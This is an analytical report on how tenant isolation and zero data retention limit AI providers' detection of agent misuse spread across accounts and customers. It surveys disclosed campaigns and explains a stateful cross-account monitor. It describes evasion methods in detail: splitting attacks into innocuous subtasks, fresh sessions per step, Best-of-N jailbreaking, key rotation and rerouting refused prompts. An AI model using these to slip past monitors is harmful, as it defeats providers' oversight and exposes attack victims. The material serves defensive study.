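# Tenant isolation and the detection of AI agent misuse across customers

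## What tenant isolation hides, and from whom

Tenant isolation is the set of technical and contractual barriers that stop customers of a shared computing service from accessing each other's data. Stricter forms also stop the company that runs the service from accessing it. Cloud companies have long sold tenant isolation to organisations that share machines, and companies that sell AI agents now sell it too. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. A customer, or tenant, is an organisation or person with its own contract and its own separate space on the service. An account is one set of credentials, either for logging in or for the API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model. One customer may have hundreds of accounts, and one attacker may hold accounts under several customers.

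Suppose three small firms sign up with the same provider, the company that runs the model and is accountable for its misuse. A user at a web-design studio asks an agent to list which of a manufacturer's servers can be reached from the public internet and what software they run. A user at an IT support firm asks for a script that checks whether a list of usernames and passwords still works on that manufacturer's login page. A user at a backup company asks the agent to compress some large folders on the manufacturer's network and copy them to outside storage overnight. Agents often do work like this for honest people. Seen together, though, the three requests look like reconnaissance, a break-in and data theft, probably with one person behind all three firms.

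Real attackers have used the method in this example, though the firms are invented. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent against thirty targets. A program outside the model split the work into small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or validating credentials, and Anthropic recognised the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues also built an attack of this kind, and a standard monitor, which judges one agent's transcript at a time, mostly missed it. In a separate case, OpenAI (2025) banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that it traced to one Russian-language operator, who was using them to develop malware.

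### Where a request goes and what stays behind

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output is added to the conversation. In the simplest setup, the customer's software stores the conversation and resends all of it at every step, so a fifty-step task reaches the provider as fifty requests, each longer than the last. The provider's servers decrypt each request, automated classifiers check it for signs of misuse, the model computes a response, and the servers send it back.

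Providers can keep copies of customer data in several places. They cache the model's intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same long opening twice. Anthropic holds this cache in memory and deletes it on expiry, according to its *API and data retention*, while OpenAI may write it, encrypted, to local storage on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps an abuse monitoring log, by default for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Some features need stored data to work, so Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days and, when it hosts the agent itself, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

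Other copies are kept outside the provider. The customer may log everything on its own machines. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, when a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service, the cloud provider is the data processor, and any retained data stays in that provider's environment. Websites and outside tool servers that the agent contacts keep what they receive under their own rules. Some customers also use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many model hosts, often the cheapest. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, points out that every company along the route can see the entire prompt and response, and that a privacy setting binds only the first of them.

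### Four barriers under one name

"Isolation" covers four barriers, and a customer can have some without the others. The most basic one separates customers from each other, so the studio's staff and agents cannot open the IT firm's files. It does not stop the provider from comparing customers, and contracts tend to allow that. For example, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) includes "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the services for which the company may process customer data. A provider under no further restriction can compare the three firms' requests and find the same manufacturer in all of them.

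A stricter promise keeps the provider's staff from reading the content. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. No employee can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open material in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access is logged. Software still processes all the content, so the provider can still compare accounts. If a provider rules out human review entirely, no one can examine a suspicious cluster and decide whether it is an attack or three firms with a client in common. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

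Deletion causes most of the damage to detection because it prevents the provider from comparing new requests with old ones. Its usual commercial form is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing a request. When the IT firm's account asks for its script, the studio's request from last week no longer exists, so the provider cannot compare the two. OpenAI concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluate each interaction individually, although some serious risks show only across several. Deletion can also hide misuse by a single person. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one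 conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. These exceptions would be of little use against the three firms. If the classifiers find each request harmless, only their low scores are kept, not the content. ZDR can also leave gaps in the records of a single customer. OpenAI lets an approved customer choose it for the whole organisation or project by project, so a provider may be able to review the past activity of one department's agents but not another's.

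The last barrier keeps content from the provider's automated systems as well. Operators of end-to-end encrypted messaging accept this barrier completely, since they relay text they cannot read. A company that hosts a model ordinarily cannot, because the model needs readable text, but it can accept the barrier for everything it stores. It commonly does this with customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls and can withdraw. These keys hide content only from the people and systems that cannot use them. In one design OpenAI has announced, its staff hold no copy of the keys, but automated systems still review the content. If the customer withdraws the keys, automated systems also lose access to the stored history, which affects detection much as deleting it would.

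Two systems from 2026, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, give automated review access to a history that the customer stores, but keep the provider's staff out. Letting software read one customer's history is different from letting it compare that history with another customer's, and detecting the three-firm attack requires that comparison.

### Levels of view

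A monitor can examine a single request, a session (one run of an agent on a task), all activity from one account, all activity from one customer's accounts, or activity across all customers. The table shows what content the provider can see at each level when each barrier applies alone. The last row adds a level that spans multiple providers.

| Level of view | Customers separated from each other | Staff kept out | Content deleted after each request | Automated systems kept out |
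|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Open | Open to software | Open while the request runs | Closed |
| Session | Open | Open to software | Open as far as the latest request repeats the history | Closed |
| Account | Open | Open to software | Closed, apart from leftover classifier results | Closed |
| Customer | Open | Open to software | Closed, apart from leftover classifier results | Closed |
| All customers | Open | Open to software | Closed, apart from leftover classifier results | Closed |
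| Several providers | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Even after earlier requests are deleted, a check can often still cover the whole session, because each new request in an agent's loop usually includes the earlier steps. A check on the fiftieth request can read the previous forty-nine. An attacker can prevent this by starting a new session for every subtask.

"Closed" applies only to content. OpenAI does not count account details, usage statistics or billing information as customer content, and its administrative audit logs, which record events such as new users and new API keys, continue unchanged under ZDR, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. A provider would still know that the studio, the IT firm and the backup company exist, when they were active and how they paid, but not that all three had asked about the same manufacturer.

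What is visible also depends on who is looking. A customer with complete logs can see all of its own activity, down to single requests, but none of any other customer's. The model's developer may see less than the customer does. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the entire data flow stays in the provider's environment. An attacker who bought the same model from Anthropic, Amazon and Google would therefore seem to leave only part of the evidence with each company.

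When activity is spread over several providers, none of them can see all of it, however much data each one stores. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. In the February 2026 edition, OpenAI wrote that threat actors may use different models at different points of their work. Neither report gives a rate, and the known cases are probably an undercount, because a provider learns of one only when the activity on its own service reveals the rest. Routers that serve many customers and many model hosts are an exception because they handle traffic that no single host sees, though they may have the least reason of any party to look for misuse.

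### Why customers want isolation

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that several technology firms limit their use of advanced models for fear of exposing intellectual property. For law firms, banks and drug makers, the difficulty is rules about who may see certain material at all. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, who named privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports among such material. Many wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people, already trained and cleared. When another company holds its data, a customer also has to notify its own customers and change contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that in Europe, retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the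 EU's data protection law, and under the rules for health and financial records.

Much of this comes from product announcements, and a company that sells privacy has reason to overstate the demand for it. But Anthropic acknowledged that demand against its own interest in a risk report that Axios quotes. It expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular with customers and to pose "real risks" to its business.

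Customers also have better evidence of the danger of a breach than they did a year ago. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing bait. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos* that the bait was cloud keys, hostnames, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else, so any later use of one would identify the route that had leaked it. Intruders had got into at least three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Somebody tried stolen cloud keys within hours. McDaniel, whose employer sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts, adds that one AI lab pulled the planted links from roughly two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention (ZDR). After publication, the router OpenRouter removed three providers and took 125 endpoints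 off its list of those eligible for ZDR.

Some of these routes ran through open marketplaces where the cheapest seller gets the request, so the figures are a poor guide to a direct contract with a large provider. They do support the customers' instinct that a stored copy can be stolen. They also show that deletion is a weak safeguard, because the customer cannot check from outside that it happened and an intruder who reads traffic as it arrives does not need a log.

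Agents make both secrecy and monitoring more important. A chat message contains what an employee chose to type, but an agent with access to internal systems also pulls in source code, emails, database records and sometimes passwords. Whatever its tools return goes to the model as part of the next request, and longer tasks gather more of this data. Monitoring matters more because agents misbehave through actions. Pramod and colleagues note that nobody can recall data once it has leaked, so discovering the misbehaviour weeks later may be too late to help. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which, as Pogorelec summarises it, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and retained stolen credentials between sessions. Agents can also be dangerous without an attacker, and OpenAI wants to catch those that carry on after their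 user has told them to stop.

Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers. Anthropic finds this misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief who logs in with stolen credentials works inside the victim's tenant and under the victim's contract. If that contract provides for zero retention, the provider deletes the thief's prompts as promptly as the victim's own.

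## Forms of misuse that spread over several accounts

A provider may have to piece together an attacker's activity from several accounts. Such cases in the misuse reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI take five forms, depending on what connects the accounts: one operation divided into tasks, one prompt sent in many versions, a banned user who comes back, a stock of fake accounts used to copy a model, or a thief holding other customers' keys.

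When misuse spreads over several accounts, comparing them sometimes reveals misuse that no single account shows. Often, though, the misuse is already evident in one account, and the comparison only finds the other accounts involved. A provider that could not compare accounts would still catch this second kind, but would leave part of it running. Ownership also matters, since cross-account detection compares several accounts that may all belong to one customer, while cross-customer detection compares accounts that belong to different customers.

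### One operation divided into tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's own account of the attack on about thirty targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. Anthropic eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

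Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts the group used, or whether they belonged to more than one customer. Scanning and credential testing at machine speed would stand out in a single account's history, so activity in one account may well have triggered the first alarm. Comparing accounts probably mattered more over the next ten days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the operation against roughly 50 organisations. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They worked in parallel on break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign government networks, a search for flaws in security products, malware, and bulk collection of public documents. They took student data from an education-technology company,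 got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic banned "accounts associated with the actors", but the report again omits how many there were and how the company first noticed them.

The lines of work shared tools and infrastructure, and the operators carried target lists, standing instructions and stolen credentials from one session to the next. This helps an attacker, but it also gives the provider evidence, because a session that opens by loading a list of targets and stolen passwords is suspicious even if the provider has no record of earlier ones. Pogorelec cites this operation to explain why Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system looks for patterns across requests, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether one customer's history would have been enough to detect it.

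A smaller case in the September report is better evidence for comparing customers. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build surveillance malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. The accounts were spread over 16 single-user organisations, each nominally a separate customer. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well when the operator broke the work into what looked like ordinary web development and spread it over later, smaller sessions. The company does not say what led it to the 16 organisations. Zero data retention played no part, since Anthropic routinely keeps conversations from its consumer plans.

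Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes an even clearer example. In a campaign OpenAI named ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking malware developers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single session, making one small improvement to their malware each time. Because each account had only one session, reviewing its history would reveal no more than reviewing that session.

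Other groups divide the work simply because they have staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The API powered a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, while staff used ChatGPT accounts to write advertisements, translate messages and press victims for increasingly large payments. The scammers' own messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

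OpenAI does not say how it found this network, but the people using the ChatGPT accounts hid very little. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Others had the model write status reports that listed each victim and estimated how much money was left to extract. The chatbot may have been harder to identify as part of a scam, because a legal dating service could also use a flirtatious receptionist. If so, OpenAI needed evidence from the ChatGPT accounts to understand what its API customer was doing.

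### One prompt sent in many versions

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Attackers exploit this with Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 78 percent chance of at least one success.

Anthropic gives this technique as its first example of why it must keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. There is little public evidence of its use in practice. The closest documented case is in the September report's section on model copying. An AI laboratory that Anthropic does not name sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then used the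 successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Anthropic does not say when the test happened, how many accounts it involved or how the company noticed it. If one account made twelve thousand attempts at the same thing, they would be easy to see in its recent history, perhaps in just a few hours of it. Detection would require comparing customers only if the attacker spread the attempts so thinly that each account made one or two. Attackers have an obvious reason to do this, but neither company has published a case in which they did.

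### Banned users who return

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus to change how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell access. The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

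Anthropic banned all the associated accounts that month. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The scientists kept using Claude through partners that offer zero data retention. The developer also changed the platform so that biology prompts likely to be refused went to other companies' models.

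The first sign was a single request, which a classifier caught without needing any record of earlier requests. But the operator returned as a new customer, and a provider can recognise an old customer under a new name only by comparing the two. Anthropic does not say how it identified the new accounts. Some of its insight clearly came from the developers' own sessions, which ran through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel. In those sessions the developers discussed the scientists as customers and had Claude write much of the rerouting code. Anthropic would have known much less if the developers had used the zero-retention channel for their own sessions too.

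Some people spread their misuse over several accounts before any of them is banned. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. He used a program that requested the material in fixed batches, and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", so any one account could have revealed what he was doing, and comparing accounts helped to find the other 28. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detection around the pattern of his requests.

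OpenAI has had returning users too, including, it says, the people behind the probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts. Returning users may also turn up at another provider. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service led Anthropic to an account writing Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

### Fake accounts used to copy a model

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill a model without permission, which requires a very large number of outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over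 13 million of the exchanges.

Those totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as an agent produces in fourteen tasks of fifty steps each. The prompts could also look harmless. Anthropic's example is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any business might want. The pattern appeared when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Of the five forms, this one most strongly supports cross-customer detection, because most of the accounts posed as separate customers and the misuse consisted of their combined exchanges.

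Besides reading and comparing prompts, Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By September the scale had grown. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved quickly to a second. Alibaba had added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A classifier can look for an instruction like that in a single request, so part of the misuse could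 be detected without comparing accounts.

The laboratories mostly bought access to these accounts from proxy services, which register accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards and resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two accounts with the same payment card may therefore have only a supplier in common, and a provider that treats them as one actor will sometimes be wrong.

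The same kind of supplier served a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. Anthropic found that the deception could not be detected from any single exchange, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. The studio used many throwaway organisations. Anthropic says it often shuts down accounts from such proxy networks through its general checks for account abuse, which look for fake customers rather than fraud against the public.

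### Stolen credentials of legitimate customers

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from its customers. The attacker switched between keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. The attacker tracked 42 targets, broke into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

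Anthropic does not disclose how it noticed, how many keys were involved or how many customers they were stolen from. The evidence within each account would be a change in behaviour, such as a retailer's chatbot key suddenly being used to test the security of a political party's website. The thief leaves less evidence under each key by rotating them, and the clearest remaining sign may be that attacks on the same organisations have begun from the accounts of unrelated customers.

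In another case, one account's activity could have been enough to detect the misuse, because the break-ins ran under a single key for roughly three weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took the key from a victim and used it against other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner could also have found the misuse in its own logs or perhaps on its bill. A third thief, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole an AI vendor's keys to several providers' models and switched the attacks to those keys. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure hit about thirty AI companies in four days.

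Credential theft and reselling also undermine the assumption that each account is used by one person. Anthropic found an account with more than a dozen unrelated users, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A monitor that evaluates such an account as a whole will mix together the behaviour of different people.

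### How far one account's history goes

For most published cases outside cybercrime, the reports state whether the company removed one account or several. The table gives the counts for three parts of Anthropic's September report and for OpenAI's February report.

| Cases | Total | One account | Several accounts | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, influence operations | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
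| Anthropic, surveillance | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI, all cases | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 32 cases involved a single account, and some of these were large. One account at a French advertising agency produced nearly 9,000 articles for about 70 fake news sites. In another case, OpenAI learned about a harassment programme with at least hundreds of staff because an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement kept asking ChatGPT to polish status reports.

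The number of cases with several accounts overstates how often detection requires comparing accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, but eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. The Iranian propaganda case links three institutions, each with one account. In cases like these, the decisive evidence seems to have been in a single account, with the others adding detail.

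Detecting misuse can require a long history even when only one account is involved. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to buy restricted goods through third countries, and Anthropic notes that each request for a quote or a supplier looked mundane by itself. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets split its work so that no one session revealed the purpose. Zero data retention would erase the history that links such sessions. The published evidence supports keeping one account's history considerably more strongly than it supports comparing customers.

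Much of the linking evidence also came from outside the provider. OpenAI began one investigation after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how investigators connected two networks by watching which accounts on X reposted each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started from AI-generated posts on social media and widened to a fake research institute. Public posts helped because influence operations have to publish something. Such evidence will be less useful against malware developers and spies, who don't need to publish anything.

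Anthropic tied at least four people to media outlets of an Iranian opposition group, although their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. They all used the same agent platform, and every workspace contained the same written playbook. Anthropic apparently connected them by comparing what the accounts contained, since account details would not have revealed the link.

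### Why the reports are a biased sample

Providers can report only the misuse they were able to find. The table omits any operation divided so well that nobody connected the pieces, which makes single-account cases look more common than they are. Misuse under zero data retention must also be badly under-represented. The September report mentions it only in the section on biology, where Anthropic learned about the hidden traffic largely from accounts without that arrangement. The choice of cases may have the opposite effect and make single-account misuse look rarer, since Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. That selection leaves out ordinary cases, such as a man asking for a phishing email from his only account.

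The companies also have a stake in the conclusion. Anthropic published its September report three months after it began requiring data retention for its most capable models, and it ends the biology section by calling retention necessary for safe access. Yet only one of the misuse cases, an attempt at model copying, involved those models. Anthropic credits their stronger safeguards for the absence of cyber misuse. That may be right, but it means the report offers little evidence of what the retention rule catches. In the copying cases, Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and TechInformed noted in February that none of the three laboratories had publicly responded. One of the campaigns in OpenAI's June report included false claims about OpenAI.

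Outsiders can check the public traces, such as websites and posts, but not the conversations. Reuters wrote of "allegedly malicious uses" in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's admissions of failure deserve more trust, because a company gains little by inventing them. For example, Anthropic concedes that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied across many sessions and nothing intervened.

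Neither company reports how many accounts its investigators examined or how many innocent customers they suspected. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

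## How evidence from many accounts adds up

A provider that suspects a hidden operation usually has several weak signs of it and no proof. The benefit of comparing accounts depends on how strong those signs are together, which the provider can calculate using odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

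Suppose a provider examines a group of ten sessions. Before anyone looks inside, the odds that such a group is a campaign, meaning one misuse operation run through several sessions, are one in a million. Each session turns out to contain something mildly suspicious, perhaps a script that tests passwords, which is four times as likely in a campaign as in ordinary work. Reading one session raises the odds to 4 in a million. If all ten sessions belong together and each is independent evidence, reading them all gives

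(1 / 1,000,000) × 4^10 = 1,048,576 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.05,

or roughly even odds. Now suppose that five of the sessions belong to one customer and five to another, and that the provider may not compare the two. Each half multiplies the odds by only 4^5, or 1,024, which leaves them at about 1 in 1,000.

| What the provider can compare | Sessions | Odds of a campaign | Innocent groups for each real campaign at those odds |
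|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 1 | 4 in a million | 250,000 |
| One of two isolated customers | 5 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Both customers together | 10 | About even | About 1 |

A provider could reasonably investigate a group of accounts if the odds that it is a campaign are even. If the odds were 1 in 1,000, the provider would investigate about a thousand innocent groups for every campaign it found.

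If the campaign continues, each customer's half will eventually contain ten sessions and reach even odds too, but by then the operation will have run twenty sessions. With ten isolated customers it would have run about a hundred. Isolation therefore delays the detection of a long campaign and may completely prevent the detection of a short one. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applies a standard statistical result to this delay:

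average time to detection ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the false-alarm rate the provider will accept, and D is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio from a real campaign in each period. Khilar uses weeks as the period, but the formula works the same way for sessions. With α at one in a million and D at ln 4, it gives the ten sessions in the example. Dividing the evidence equally between two isolated customers halves D for each and doubles the wait.

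Real campaigns are less consistent than the example. Suppose a monitor flags 20 percent of sessions in campaigns and 5 percent of ordinary sessions. A flag still multiplies the odds by four, but a session without a flag multiplies them by 0.84, because 80 percent of campaign sessions and 95 percent of ordinary sessions have no flag. D falls from about 1.39 to about 0.14, so the provider needs roughly 100 sessions instead of ten.

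### When the multiplication fails

Sessions are rarely independent. Ten employees of a security company testing one client's defences will all write suspicious-looking scripts, and after seeing the first script, the provider should expect the others. If the first session has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each of the other nine adds only 1.5, the combined ratio is about 154, instead of the roughly one million it would be if all ten were independent with a ratio of 4. The odds of a campaign are then about 1 in 6,500. If the later sessions are copies of the first, they add no further evidence.

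Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. When three firms ask about the same manufacturer, the shared target may be more revealing than anything in the separate requests. Each request could have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so multiplying the three ratios would give almost no evidence, even if the combination would be very unusual for unrelated firms.

The calculation also assumes that the ten sessions belong together. The provider has to pick them out of millions using some link, such as a shared payment card, internet address or target, or similar wording. The link can also be evidence of a campaign. If it is a hundred times as common within campaigns as within ordinary groups, the provider needs only seven mildly suspicious sessions to reach even odds. If the link is false, the provider multiplies evidence about different people as though it concerned one person.

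Without a link between accounts, the provider has to search for suspicious groups. If 5 percent of ordinary sessions contain a script that tests passwords, about 50 of every 1,000 will have one, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten of those 50. A monitor that searches freely will therefore find suspicious groups where no campaign exists, and the starting odds that any group found this way is a real campaign are far below one in a million.

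Khilar studied this problem in real traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, treating each disguised internet address as an account. Khilar added a simulated campaign to copy a model to each week's traffic, run through 50 accounts that each sent about as many queries as an ordinary user. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. Monitors that searched for groups of accounts with jointly unusual queries caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent of weeks. Khilar measured these rates on 17 weeks of traffic held back until the design was final, so they are more credible than results on the data used for tuning.

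Ordinary users also act in groups. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive ordinary group of the same week. Khilar simulated an honest team that put a standard set of mathematics questions to the model from three or ten accounts. One version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it did for copying. A provider can tell from such an alarm that some accounts are coordinated, but not why. By one measure, coordination among ordinary users doubled between two periods of the same log, so a provider cannot rely on a fixed threshold.

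The high catch rates depended on campaigns making up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts being compared. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no monitor that both kept its false alarms near the intended rate and caught campaigns reliably. A large provider would usually face much smaller shares. In pools Khilar assembled from a year of traffic, the campaign's accounts as a group would still have exceeded the alarm threshold, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts.

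Partial links helped a great deal with this problem. When given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method identified 96 to 100 percent of the full set. The test favoured the monitor because it assumed the campaign's size was known and set the threshold using the same weeks it tested. Still, it suggests that comparing content is most useful when a provider already knows some of the accounts and wants to find the rest.

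### How a stateful monitor works

A single-context monitor evaluates each request or session on its own. A stateful monitor stores information about earlier activity and uses it to evaluate new activity. Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor in 2026 that works on live traffic, so it can block a request before the model answers. It processes each new request in five steps.

A language model first reads the request and the conversation so far, then gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This step is ordinary single-context monitoring. A second model then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

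The monitor compares the request's embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of earlier requests. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster. The monitor merges clusters that repeatedly match the same requests.

Each cluster has a buffer, a short list of its most suspicious entries with their scores. The monitor removes duplicates, so repeated copies of one text do not count as additional evidence. A cluster qualifies for closer review if the sum of the highest scores in its buffer exceeds a threshold and enough of those scores are individually high. Adding scores resembles adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. But the scores are not true likelihood ratios, so Brown and colleagues had to set the thresholds by trial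 on separate data.

In the last step, another language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious entries in the cluster, which may come from many accounts, and decides whether to allow the request. A request can also reach this step if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. Under its instructions, the model should treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and should not refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

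Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC.

O(...) means that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The first term is for the suspicion score, which takes about the same computation however much history there is. In the second, d is the length of the embedding and M is the number of clusters, so dM is the work of comparing the request with every cluster centre and M log M is the work of sorting the results. In the last term, C is the computation used by the model that reads across accounts, and q is 1 if the monitor calls that model and 0 if it does not.

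Clustering greatly reduces the number of comparisons the monitor has to make. With a million earlier transcripts in a thousand clusters, it makes a thousand comparisons for each request, instead of the million needed to check the request against every transcript. Comparing all the transcripts with each other would take about a trillion. Rebuilding the clusters in batches, as Anthropic's Clio system does offline, would be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

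| Step | What the monitor must keep | Customer content? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The suspicion score | No |
| Embed | Nothing, once the cluster's centre is up to date | No |
| Assign to a cluster | One centre per cluster and a record of which clusters overlap | Derived from content |
| Accumulate | Text of suspicious entries, with scores and session identifiers | Yes |
| Escalate | Nothing new, but it reads the stored text | Yes |

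Zero data retention rules out the buffer, so the last step would have nothing to read. The design is compatible with a rule that only keeps staff from viewing the content. A provider could also run a separate copy of the monitor for each customer. Each copy would work as designed, but it would have only a third of the traces from an operation spread evenly over three customers.

### How much the stateful monitor caught

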